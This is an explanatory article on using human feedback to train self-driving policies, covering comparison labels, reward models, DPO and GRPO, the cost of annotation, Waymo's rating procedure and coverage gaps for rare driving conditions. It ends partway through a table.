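# Human feedback in reinforcement learning for driving: annotation cost and gaps across driving conditions

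## How a driving policy learns from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. In self-driving cars, the model is a driving policy, which turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. People watch the policy drive and pick the better of two manoeuvres, give a score, or take the wheel when they dislike what is happening. Training then makes the kind of driving they approved of more likely. Human judgements cost money, and people can judge only the driving they are shown. Many driving conditions (combinations of road type, weather, light, traffic and event, such as a flooded road at night) therefore get few judgements or none, and the policy's behaviour in them is much less certain.

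### Imitation, reward and their limits

Some driving policies choose from a fixed set of actions. The policy in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) picks one of five at each step: move left, move right, keep the lane, accelerate or slow down. Other policies produce a trajectory, a path over the next few seconds given as positions at set times. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a project involving the carmaker Li Auto, uses trajectories of 8 positions covering 4 seconds.

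Training often starts with imitation, in which engineers record people driving and train the policy to do what the human driver did in the same situation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) notes that a policy trained this way can at best match the person it copies. Demonstrating also demands more of people than giving feedback, which only requires them to recognise a good outcome. For driving, Li and colleagues add that recordings mix many drivers, and simple copying captures only their average. That average can be bad driving. If half the drivers pass a stalled car on the left and half on the right, the mean path runs into the car. Generative models avoid this failure because they can represent several ways of handling one scene, but the most frequent behaviour in the recordings still dominates. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, pedestrians or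 cyclists and a parked vehicle occupy the lane ahead. The imitation-trained policy mostly plans to follow behind, while a more assertive driver would use the oncoming lane to go round.

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, usually in simulation, while a reward function that someone has to write assigns a number to each step. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring a higher total. Wang and colleagues' initial reward function gives −10 for a collision, −1 for a lane change and a speed term that reaches 1 at the speed limit. Ten lane changes are thus penalised as heavily as a collision, though no driver would consider them equally bad. The function also ignores how close the car gets to the vehicle ahead before pulling out, which their annotators turned out to care about. More generally, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function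 Features*, explain that people find it hard to choose hand-coded features that represent what users want, and that a poor set gives a reward that fails to model users' preferences. Human feedback avoids this problem by letting people judge driving without having to write down why it is good.

The resulting policy can be tested in open loop or closed loop. An open-loop test compares a planned trajectory with references, such as what a human driver did, without letting the plan change what happens next. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, in simulation or on the road, so a small error in one second changes where the car is in the next. Wang and colleagues tested in closed loop, with 1,000 simulated drives for each model. Li and colleagues measured open-loop distances between planned and recorded positions, and found that these distances were a poor indicator of whether a plan overtook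 the vehicle ahead, because a plan could overtake and still score badly if it did so faster or slower than the recorded driver. They therefore also asked five annotators to compare plans, without telling them which model had produced each one.

### What people do and what the learner receives

The most common form of feedback is the comparison, in which a person watches two clips of driving and picks the better one. The learner receives a preference pair, which consists of two trajectories, ideally for the same scene, and a label for the winner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people clips of 1 to 2 seconds and also let them answer that the clips were equally good or impossible to compare. People took 3 to 5 seconds to answer on average. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people found it much easier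 to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Lane changes need longer clips, and Wang and colleagues used 5 and 8 seconds.

A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which action A always looks worth 1 to the evaluator, while action B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A wins most comparisons, although B averages 4. In driving, this can become a safety problem. A brisk manoeuvre that looks slightly better in nine clips and nearly hits someone in the tenth wins nine comparisons out of ten. One remedy is to ask evaluators for more than a choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects both preferences and reasons, using 350 human-labelled queries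 for simulated off-road navigation, and trains one network to predict both.

With a score, a person rates a single trajectory on a scale, and the learner receives that number. Unlike a comparison, a score can express how good or bad the driving was. But Casper and colleagues point out that people calibrate scores poorly, that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing, and that annotators agree less with one another. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book about language models, that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. Even when annotators can mark one answer as much better than another, developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss before training.

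A takeover happens when a human, or a stand-in expert, takes control from the policy. The learner receives the moment of the takeover, the policy's driving up to that point and what the human did next. This feedback comes from real driving, but the driver may not have explained why they took over. Li and colleagues sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find scenes where driving style matters, after searching manually proved inefficient.

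People can also rate continuously, adjusting a value while they watch the policy act. The learner receives a stream of numbers instead of one judgment per clip. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts each evaluator's stream into preference pairs and fits a separate reward model for each evaluator. The method then relabels the pairs by a vote among these models, so the labels depend less on any one person's habits.

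### From judgements to a trained policy

Developers usually start with a policy that already drives passably after training by imitation or on a hand-written reward. They sample trajectories from it and show them to people. Sampling from the policy matters because people then judge the kind of driving it produces. Wang and colleagues collected 6,000 sets of clips this way in the traffic simulator SUMO.

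Next comes the reward model, a network trained on the judgements to predict how good a trajectory is. It takes in a trajectory with its scene and returns one number, r. Nobody supplies that number in a comparison, so training has to find values that account for the choices people made. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests:

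P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a person chooses A is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues liken this calculation to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. When A's reward is higher by 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss across all pairs. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps one careless label from having too much influence.

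For a whole trajectory, r can be the sum of rewards at each step. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses this version for autonomous vehicles, with annotators choosing the more ethically appropriate of two trajectories. Wang and colleagues used a simpler reward model, a classifier that labels a clip as preferred or not preferred.

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a high reward does not by itself mean that a trajectory is safe. Lambert makes a related point about the labels, which record only that one option was preferred to the alternative shown. One plan is still labeled as preferred even if both run a red light.

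The last step optimises the policy against the reward model while holding it near its starting point. In the usual form, training maximises

average reward - β × divergence from the starting policy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how differently the two policies distribute probability over possible trajectories, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of output it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift to trajectories whose predicted reward is high only because the reward model is wrong about them. This is called over-optimisation, in which real quality falls while predicted reward rises.

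Driving researchers have used other restraints. Wang and colleagues froze most of the network and retrained only its last two layers. Li and colleagues added an imitation term that rewards the new policy for keeping the old one's behaviour. Caution made sense because their preference training set held 66,693 frames, while their largest pretraining set held 6 million samples. None of these restraints adds human judgements for driving conditions missing from the labels, so the reward model still scores those conditions without any human comparisons to support the score.

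Developers can repeat the whole cycle as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues found that training with labels gathered only at the start could fail badly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies.

### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models, needs no separate reward model. The exact solution to the penalised objective above multiplies the starting policy's probability for each trajectory by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a term that depends only on the scene. Both trajectories in a pair share the scene, so this term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers can train the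 policy directly on the pairs. For example, if β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred trajectory and halved that of the other, the implied chance that a person prefers the first is 0.8. Each update raises the probability of preferred trajectories relative to rejected ones, with the largest changes where the current policy ranks a pair wrongly. DPO is simpler to run because it needs no fresh sampling during training, but it learns only from the pairs already collected. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text tasks; *DriveDPO* (2025) extends the approach to end-to-end driving, where one model goes from sensor data to a plan.

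*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps a reward but changes how training uses it. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each update and trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, against which it compares each result. GRPO drops the second network. It samples several outputs for the same input, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four trajectories for one scene earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, their scores become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last trajectory more likely and the first less likely. Li and colleagues sampled eight trajectories per scene and rewarded closeness to a recorded human trajectory in the desired style, so human judgement entered through the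 choice of recordings and not through a learned reward model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a weakness of GRPO on problems with right and wrong answers. When every sample in a group succeeds, or every sample fails, the relative scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The same problem would arise in a very hard driving scene with a pass-or-fail reward. A graded reward such as distance mostly avoids it.

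### Origin and first uses in driving

Inferring what people want from what they choose is an idea from revealed preference theory in economics, and researchers were training agents on human ratings and rankings well before 2017. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach practical for deep neural networks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched conventional reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. In the racing game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for much of each run, but Christiano and colleagues noted that it "gets confused by changes in background".

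Early work on driving used smaller reward models. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people compared pairs of simulated trajectories, and the algorithm estimated how much weight people gave to seven hand-coded features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Katz and colleagues later added a feature that a neural network learned from the comparisons. The combined features predicted people's choices better than the hand-coded ones alone.

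Wang and colleagues then applied the full sequence to lane changing, using one group of annotators who preferred a cautious style and another who preferred an aggressive one. On a road with a stationary vehicle in the lane, the aggressive model made 49.1% more of its lane changes within 40 metres of the vehicle ahead than the starting policy did. The cautious model made 6.7% more beyond that distance. Feedback shifted the driving style in the intended direction, but these distances do not establish that either model was safer. The annotators also tended to avoid labelling clips that showed abnormal lane changes or possible collisions, so the reward model was trained on the least human feedback in the cases where a bad decision could do the most harm.

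## Estimating the cost of the labels

Most of the cost of human feedback is people's time, so a developer can estimate the cost from the number of judgements and the time each one takes. In Christiano and colleagues' study, evaluators took only a few seconds per comparison, but the clips were very short. Judging a car in traffic usually takes longer, and a developer may have to pay for the same judgement more than once.

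### Why the labels are expensive

A comparison between two trajectories gives the learner at most one bit of information. It gives the full bit only when the reward model gives each trajectory an equal chance of being chosen. If the model already gives one trajectory a 90% chance, the answer carries 0.47 bits on average. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 can carry up to 3.5 bits, though people score less consistently than they compare. A recording of a human driver provides far more information. At four samples a second, it supplies 20 positions every 5 seconds and requires no work beyond driving the car.

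Before answering, the rater has to work out what is happening in a moving scene, including who has priority, where a cyclist is heading and what the car could have seen. In an audit for *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for recognising driving styles, a person checked 240 labels such as "hard braking" and "close following". For each label, the auditor watched a minute of forward-facing video next to plots of the car's signals. That adds up to four hours of video for 240 short answers, not counting pausing or rewinding.

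Busy scenes take longer still. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, asked five people to rank 500 pairs of traffic simulations by how realistic they looked. The average time per pair rose from 0.7 seconds with one road user to 4.9 seconds with 10, 9.8 with 20, 29.4 with 40 and 42.1 with 80. That is roughly 0.5 to 0.75 seconds per road user at every size, so the time grew about in proportion to the number of road users. This trend is more useful than the absolute times, which may leave out viewing time, since nobody can watch two simulations of several seconds each in 0.7 seconds. Tian and Goel also say that the study was not exhaustive. Their participants had to judge every road user's movements, whereas a person rating a driving policy judges one car and can ignore traffic that never comes near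 it.

People also disagree about driving, so developers often pay several raters to answer the same question. In *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns* (2017), agreement between annotators started at 44% on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. It rose to about 60% after the researchers merged the annotations. How much people disagree depends on the question. The *DriveDNA* auditor confirmed 29 of 30 labels for slowing down before a curve and was unsure about the other one. For keeping a large gap to the vehicle ahead, the auditor confirmed 21 of 30, rejected four and could not decide on five.

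A majority vote reduces errors, but slowly. Suppose each rater picks the better trajectory 80% of the time and the raters make their mistakes independently. A vote of three is then right 89.6% of the time, and a vote of five 94.2%. Going from one rater to three triples the cost but only roughly halves the error rate. The calculation also assumes that one of the two trajectories is better. *DriveCritic* (2025) contains 5,730 pairs labelled by a single expert with more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving. *DriveJudge* (2026) re-examined those pairs and found a substantial number in which both trajectories were reasonable and the choice was a matter of taste. It removed these pairs by hand, so people spent time twice on pairs that contributed nothing to the cleaned dataset. With only one annotator, the original labels had no disagreements that could have helped identify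 these pairs.

More raters per pair means fewer pairs for the same money. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) had 21 people compare two trajectories in each of seven scenarios. The 147 answers give a good idea of how divided people are about those seven pairs, but they could have covered 147 pairs with one answer each. The survey checked whether a program's rankings looked reasonable to people. A developer training a policy for many driving conditions would have to spread the answers over many more scenarios.

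Labels also become less useful as the policy changes. People compare trajectories that one version of the policy produced, and after training the policy may drive in ways that nobody has compared. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on people's judgements of simulated traffic from one traffic model, CTG, and used it to improve two others. The share of vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 39% to 22% in TrafficGen and from 31% to 23% in BITS. With fresh feedback on each model's own traffic, the shares were 18% and 21%, so reusing the CTG labels gave most of the benefit of collecting new ones. The experiment does not show how useful labels remain over many rounds of training a single model. Cao and colleagues had not tried updating the labels and the traffic model in turn, because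 it would require intensive data collection.

Finally, a judgement made in one driving condition may be wrong in another. A gap that people accept behind a lorry on a dry road can be much too short in snow, so the developer needs labels from both. Each added factor multiplies the number of conditions. Three types of road, three kinds of weather, day or night and 11 kinds of event make 198 combinations. At 50 scenes for each, the developer has to label 9,900 scenes, without counting differences in traffic.

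### How Waymo labels a scene

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful version of the work. Its dataset, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, contains 4,021 segments of rare and difficult driving, which Waymo found in its driving logs through automated searches and manual review.

Labelling starts with choosing the critical moment, the frame at which the car has to make an important decision. A labeller first watches the whole 20-second segment to understand the event and decide what the car should do. The labeller then looks for the earliest frame in which the cameras clearly show the event. Under the instructions, the car should also have begun to respond by that frame, for example by braking or starting to change lanes. The labeller writes down the reason for the choice. The candidate trajectories start from this frame, so a poor choice would affect all the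 later scores. Slowing down may look unnecessary if the frame is too early, and there may be no good option left if it is too late.

A motion-prediction network such as Wayformer then generates up to 64 possible trajectories from the detected road users, their predicted behaviour and the map. Comparing every pair of 64 trajectories would take 2,016 comparisons, so software groups them by driving decision, including speed, acceleration and lane changes. It then samples from the groups, typically taking the leftmost, middle and rightmost paths. This usually leaves fewer than 12 candidates.

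People select three of these trajectories. At least one has to show good or appropriate driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse. The raters view them in a tool that combines camera images, the map and the positions of other road users, and they can step through time to see how each trajectory would have turned out. The other road users keep to their recorded movements, so if the car would have hit a cyclist, the rater cannot tell whether the cyclist would have braked.

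Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and the rater deducts points for faults on five criteria.

| Criterion | What the rater checks | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near misses and other unsafe situations | 2 |
| Legality | Traffic law, including behaviour around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Whether the car responds in time | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
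| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes and overreaction | 1 |

Raters sum the deductions, so a trajectory that reacts late to a merging van and then brakes harder than necessary loses 3 points and scores 7. They may deduct more when several faults occur together. Read literally, the rules are lenient about a single serious fault. A trajectory that ended in a collision but had no other fault would score 8, although Waymo treats 6 as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. A collision will often also involve a late reaction or a traffic violation, which would lower the score to 6 or 4 before any extra deduction.

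Waymo has published few labels for this much work. It released scores for the 479 validation segments, with three trajectories each, which makes 1,437 scores. A developer who prefers comparisons can turn each scene's three scores into three preference pairs if no two are equal, so the scores also yield at most 1,437 pairs. The 2,037 training segments have no scores, and Waymo withheld the labels for the test segments for its 2025 challenge. Xu and colleagues sort the segments into 11 scenario types, so an average type has about 44 scored scenes. The 198 combinations in the earlier example would average 2.4 scored scenes each.

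The scores also apply only near the three trajectories that people rated. In its Rater Feedback Score (RFS), an open-loop test, Waymo gives a plan the score of a rated trajectory that it follows closely, and lowers the score as the plan moves away. A plan far from all three gets the minimum score of 4. In one scene, raters had scored staying in the lane and changing lanes, and a model that planned a fast path between the two received a 4. That path may well have been bad, but a good plan equally far from the rated trajectories would have received the same score. As policies change and produce such plans, people must rate new trajectories for scenes that raters have already studied.

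### Crowdsourced labels and ratings of simulated traffic

Some projects reduced the cost by using simpler scenes and less specialised raters. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a labelling platform and hired about 100 crowdworkers, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers labelled 30 tasks, mostly simulated robots and video games. Three were driving tasks in a simulator called SMARTS: cruising on a three-lane road, coping with vehicles that cut in, and turning left at an intersection. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons for each driving task, or 6,000 in total. Each clip covered 50 time steps, or 5 seconds of simulated driving.

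The workers followed a ranked list of rules. On the straight roads, a car that reached the endpoint beat one that did not, and a car that stayed on the road without crashing beat one that left the road or crashed. If these rules did not separate the cars, the faster one won, provided their average speeds differed by more than 3 metres per second. Next, the worker checked which car had stayed in the target lane. Workers could also call a pair equal.

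To test the labels, experts annotated 300 clips of the left turn, and crowdworkers then labelled clips under three sets of conditions. Accuracy was lowest when the workers had only the task description. It improved when they also saw five examples with an expert's explanation, and again when the researchers discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of expert answers. With both measures, the workers agreed with the experts 98% of the time. Agreement on driving patterns in the 2017 study was much lower, but the tasks were very different. A program could apply most of the SMARTS rules directly, since the simulator records speed, lane and collisions. High agreement on these rules does not show that crowdworkers would agree about whether a car passed a nervous cyclist too closely.

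Yuan and colleagues compared policies trained on crowdsourced labels with policies trained on a hand-written reward, which had eight components and had been adjusted over several rounds. The average success rate was 71% with the labels and 70% with the hand-written reward. Success with the labels was higher on the left turn (70% against 53%) but lower on cruising (62% against 71%) and with vehicles cutting in (80% against 85%). For these simple tasks, 2,000 cheap comparisons per task could roughly replace a carefully designed reward. However, each task had its own set of labels, so it is unclear from these results how many comparisons a new driving condition would need.

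Cao and colleagues got more preference pairs from each judgement by giving labellers more options. They took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, and used CTG to simulate five versions of each. Labellers chose the most realistic version or said that none was realistic. Each choice produced four preference pairs, because the winner beat each of the other four versions. If none was realistic, the researchers used the recorded traffic as the winner. The 500 judgements yielded at least 2,000 pairs, but these contain less information than 2,000 separate comparisons, because a judgement with six possible answers carries at most 2.6 bits and does not rank the losing versions against one another.

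The researchers set aside 400 of the judgements for training and 100 for validation, but the reward model they used was trained on only 200 samples. Under guidance to avoid collisions, the share of CTG's vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27.1% to 5.4%. When CTG had to steer vehicles towards set positions, failures fell from 38.7% to 34.1%, but the traffic's acceleration and jerk became less like those of real driving. Cao and colleagues say that anyone with driving experience could do the labelling after a short introduction, but not how many people did it. Their labels also measure how realistic the traffic is rather than how well a self-driving car should drive, so traffic in which people tailgate could be rated highly even though a developer would not want the car to copy it.

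### A budget for 10,000 scenes

Few papers report how long each label takes. The closest match to a full driving judgement is in *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 26,000 human ratings of generated driving videos, with written reasons. Each rating took about 2 minutes 8 seconds, for a total of more than 930 hours. Ten annotators worked in two groups and rated a video again when the groups' scores diverged. They judged whether the videos looked real, obeyed physics and showed safe behaviour, so the time per rating is only a guide to how long it would take to judge a driving policy. Xu and colleagues do not report how long Waymo's procedure takes or how many raters score each scene. None of these projects reports a price per label. Yuan and colleagues paid their crowdworkers but do not report the rate.

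A budget therefore has to rest on assumptions. Suppose a developer wants to label 10,000 scenes, about 50 for each of the 198 combinations above. For each scene, three raters compare three pairs of trajectories and spend 2 minutes on each comparison:

10,000 scenes × 3 pairs × 3 raters × 2 minutes = 180,000 minutes = 3,000 hours

The estimate covers 90,000 individual answers, which a majority vote reduces to 30,000 preference pairs. Each pair takes 6 minutes of labour, so at an assumed $25 an hour the total is $75,000, or $2.50 per pair. With experts at $100 an hour, it would be $300,000. These totals exclude the cost of finding the scenes, generating the trajectories, building the tools and training the raters.

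Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The most important input is therefore the one whose real value could be furthest from its assumed value. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Assumed value | Range tried | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 2 minutes | 4 seconds to 10 minutes | 100 to 15,000 |
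| Raters per pair | 3 | 1 to 5 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Pairs per scene | 3 | 1 to 5 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Scenes | 10,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 | 1,500 to 6,000 |

Time per comparison affects the estimate by far the most. Christiano and colleagues measured the low value on very short clips. The high value is a guess at how long a procedure as thorough as Waymo's might take. Tian and Goel's 42.1 seconds for a scene with 80 road users would give about 1,050 hours, and Liang and colleagues' figure would give 3,200 hours. A developer can narrow this range cheaply by timing a few raters on a hundred scenes before paying for the rest.

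Grouping comparisons by scene also saves time. If a rater needs 90 seconds to understand a scene and 30 seconds to compare a pair, three comparisons take 6 minutes on separate occasions but 3 minutes in one sitting, because the rater has to understand the scene only once. This reduces the budget to 1,500 hours. Waymo's raters likewise score all three trajectories for a scene together. However, comparing more pairs from the same scene adds no labels for conditions that have no scenes.

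The developer can also save time by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree. This doesn't change the final labels, because two matching answers already form a majority. If raters are right 80% of the time, the first two disagree on 32% of pairs, so the average number of raters per pair falls from 3 to 2.32 and the total time from 3,000 hours to 2,320. Discarding ambiguous pairs increases the time per usable label. If the developer later discards a fifth of the pairs because neither trajectory was clearly better, each remaining pair has taken 7.5 minutes instead of 6.

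A car company could manage 3,000 hours of labelling, which is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The workload becomes much harder to sustain if the developer repeats or expands the exercise. Labelling the same scenes for ten successive versions of the policy would take 30,000 hours, as would increasing the number of scenes per condition from 50 to 500. Tian and Goel estimated that one person would need about 633 days to produce the rankings for their traffic model. They don't specify the length of a day, so this could mean about 5,100 hours at 8 hours a day or 15,200 hours of continuous work. They generated the rankings automatically instead.

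Buying fewer labels can also make a model worse. When Tian and Goel trained their traffic model on only a small number of automatic rankings, it became worse than it was before, probably because of over-optimisation. The effect disappeared as they added more rankings. Human labels may not behave the same way, but the result is a reason to test a small set of labels before training a policy heavily on it. The budget also assumes that the developer can find 50 scenes for every condition, including flooded motorways at night.

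## Choosing which driving situations to label

Flooded motorways at night are hard to find in driving logs because almost all logged driving is uneventful. Suppose a developer sends raters 10,000 randomly chosen clips. If 0.03% of clips are hard cases, roughly the share Waymo found in its own driving, the sample will contain about three. A condition that occurs in one clip in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from the sample. Raters would spend nearly all of the 3,000 hours budgeted above on routine driving, such as cars staying in their lane and stopping at red lights.

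### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this problem arises both because safety-critical events are very improbable and because driving situations differ in so many ways, including the weather, the road and other people's behaviour, that the few recorded events are scattered over an enormous space. In a 2022 preprint of the paper, they illustrate the effect of many variables with a standard result. Approximating a function to within an error ε, knowing only that it never changes too abruptly, takes on the order of (1/ε)^d measurements, where d is the number of variables. For an error of 0.1, five variables require about 100,000 measurements and six require about a million.

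According to Liu and Feng, ordinary examples in perception often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for handling unbalanced data work for ratios below about a thousand to one. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from.

Rarity also makes training noisier. Each clip in a training batch contributes a gradient, which is a direction in which to adjust the network's weights, and training follows the average. Liu and Feng compare an average over all clips with one that counts every ordinary clip as zero. If the ordinary clips' gradients cancel out, both averages have the same expected value, but their variances differ:

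variance using all clips ≥ (1/p) × variance using only critical clips

Here p is the share of clips that are critical. If p is 0.03%, the variance is at least 3,333 times as high when training uses all clips as when it uses only the critical ones. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of clips, so the developer would need a batch at least 3,333 times as large to get an equally steady estimate.

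This result assumes that ordinary clips have gradients as large, on average, as critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random. A network that already handles ordinary driving well would get small gradients from ordinary clips, so the penalty would be smaller. Liu and Feng add that neither condition has to hold exactly for rarity to raise the variance.

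Training only on critical events would avoid the noise, but someone has to decide which events are critical. Crashes alone are not enough, since a vehicle as safe as a human driver has a fatal crash only about once in 100 million miles. Near misses matter too, according to the preprint, because a policy has to learn from successful escapes as well as failures. Even a recording of a crash may contain many ordinary seconds before anything goes wrong.

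### How Waymo searched its logs

Waymo's logs include automatic labels for detected objects, their tracks, their predicted movements and the map. Xu and colleagues wrote rules to search the logs using these labels, and used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to look for rare objects. They sorted the results into 11 categories.

| Category | What the search looks for |
|---|---|
| Construction | Closures that change the route, uniformed people directing traffic, abnormal road surfaces |
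| Intersections | Unprotected manoeuvres with poor visibility or heavy traffic, complex stop-sign junctions, road users breaking the law at traffic lights, cable cars |
| Pedestrians | People crossing while hidden by objects or weather, unexpected movements that call for an emergency response, unsafe behaviour towards the self-driving car |
| Cyclists | Cyclists losing control nearby, groups of cyclists |
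| Cut-ins | Oncoming or neighbouring vehicles that cut across the car's path |
| Foreign object debris | Animals, large boxes, glass or metal on the road, flooding, roadside fires, badly degraded surfaces |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Passing a blocked vehicle, merging on a freeway, vehicles in other lanes coming too close |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | Overtaking on narrow roads, passing a vehicle with an open door |
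| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
| Spotlight | Scenes with rare objects that Gemini found, though Xu and colleagues also describe them as manually selected |
| Others | Hard cases that fit no other category |

In a case study, Xu and colleagues ran the search on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. It flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed the flagged driving and kept 30% of it, about 2,070 miles or 0.03% of the original distance. Waymo used the same kind of search to build its published dataset of 4,021 segments.

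These percentages are shares of distance, but treating them as shares of clips gives a rough estimate of the saving. To find 1,000 hard cases at 0.03%, reviewers would have to screen about 3.3 million random clips. At 10 seconds each, that takes about 9,300 hours. After automatic mining, 30% of the clips are hard cases, so reviewers would screen about 3,300 clips in 9 hours. At the $25 an hour assumed earlier, the cost falls from about $231,000 to $231, plus the cost of computing and of writing the rules. At the same rate, finding the 10,000 scenes in the earlier budget would take about 93 hours, which adds 3% to the 3,000 hours of labelling.

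The saving is this large because Waymo's search raises few false alarms. Reviewers rejected 70% of the flagged miles, but these made up only about 0.08% of ordinary driving. By comparison, if 300 of a million clips were hard, a detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 10,300 clips. Only 297 of those would be hard cases, and reviewers would have to discard the other 97%.

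Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, reduced both false alarms and missed events by filtering in stages. They first trained a network to score critical moments above ordinary ones, using the same form of loss as a Bradley–Terry reward model, and discarded only the moments with clearly low scores. Then they trained a second network to separate critical moments from the remaining ordinary ones, and adjusted its last layers using only episodes that ended in a critical event. The method did better than older ones even though the data contained more than 10,000 ordinary samples for each critical one. However, the tests used a simulated moon lander and a walking robot, where failure is much easier to define than in traffic.

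Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. Xu and colleagues report how many flagged clips reviewers rejected, but not how many hard cases remain among the unflagged clips. A developer could estimate this number by reviewing a random sample of unflagged clips, but the sample would have to be very large. If reviewers found no hard cases in 10,000 unflagged clips, the true share could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. At that share, the search would have missed about as many hard cases as it found.

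The rules will probably miss some clips because they depend on perception software. If the software doesn't detect an object, a rule about that object can't select the clip. Xu and colleagues mention a flock of birds as something that is hard to handle with labels of positions and future paths. The Gemini search may help with such objects, but someone still has to decide what to search for.

Xu and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes from several datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. The top tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged around 93, and Waymo's dataset scored higher than the others throughout. This supports the claim that the scenes look unusual, but it is weaker evidence about how often they occur. The ratings were also not independent, because Gemini had been used to help select some of the scenes.

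### Building a coverage table

A large collection of hard cases can still leave out some driving conditions. In Waymo's dataset, intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories, while only 1.7% of segments show the car using an on-ramp. If the 479 segments with published scores have the same mix, about eight involve an on-ramp. Most segments come from three cities, and the other cities appear only in the test set, whose scores Waymo withheld.

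The 11 categories are also too broad to reveal some gaps. The foreign object debris category includes flooded roads, animals and broken glass, and no category records whether it was dark. A developer could therefore have hundreds of debris scenes without knowing whether any show a flooded road at night.

A coverage table makes these gaps visible. The developer first chooses the factors that could change how the car should drive. A published taxonomy provides a starting point, such as ISO 34503, an international standard for describing the conditions in which an automated driving system should operate. The developer then selects a few values for each factor, tags every labelled scene with one value per factor and counts the labels in each combination, or cell. Five factors with four values each could look like this:

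- Road: local road, arterial road, freeway, ramp
- Weather: clear, rain, fog, snow
- Light: day, dusk, lit road at night, unlit road at night
- Traffic: none, light, dense, stationary
- Event: none, cut-in, pedestrian in the road, obstruction such as debris or floodwater

These make 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 cells. With 30 labels per cell, the developer needs 30,720 labels. If each label is a preference pair that takes 6 minutes of raters' time, as in the earlier budget, labeling takes 3,072 hours.

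Thirty labels in a cell are enough to show that a reward model does no better than chance there, but not to distinguish a fairly good model from a very good one. If the model ranks 80% of 30 new pairs correctly, its true accuracy in that cell could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 94%.

The next table shows how quickly random sampling becomes impractical. Its shares are invented, and it assumes the developer starts with one label for each of 10,000 random clips.

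| Cell | Share of clips | Labels from 10,000 random clips | Further random clips needed to reach 30 labels |
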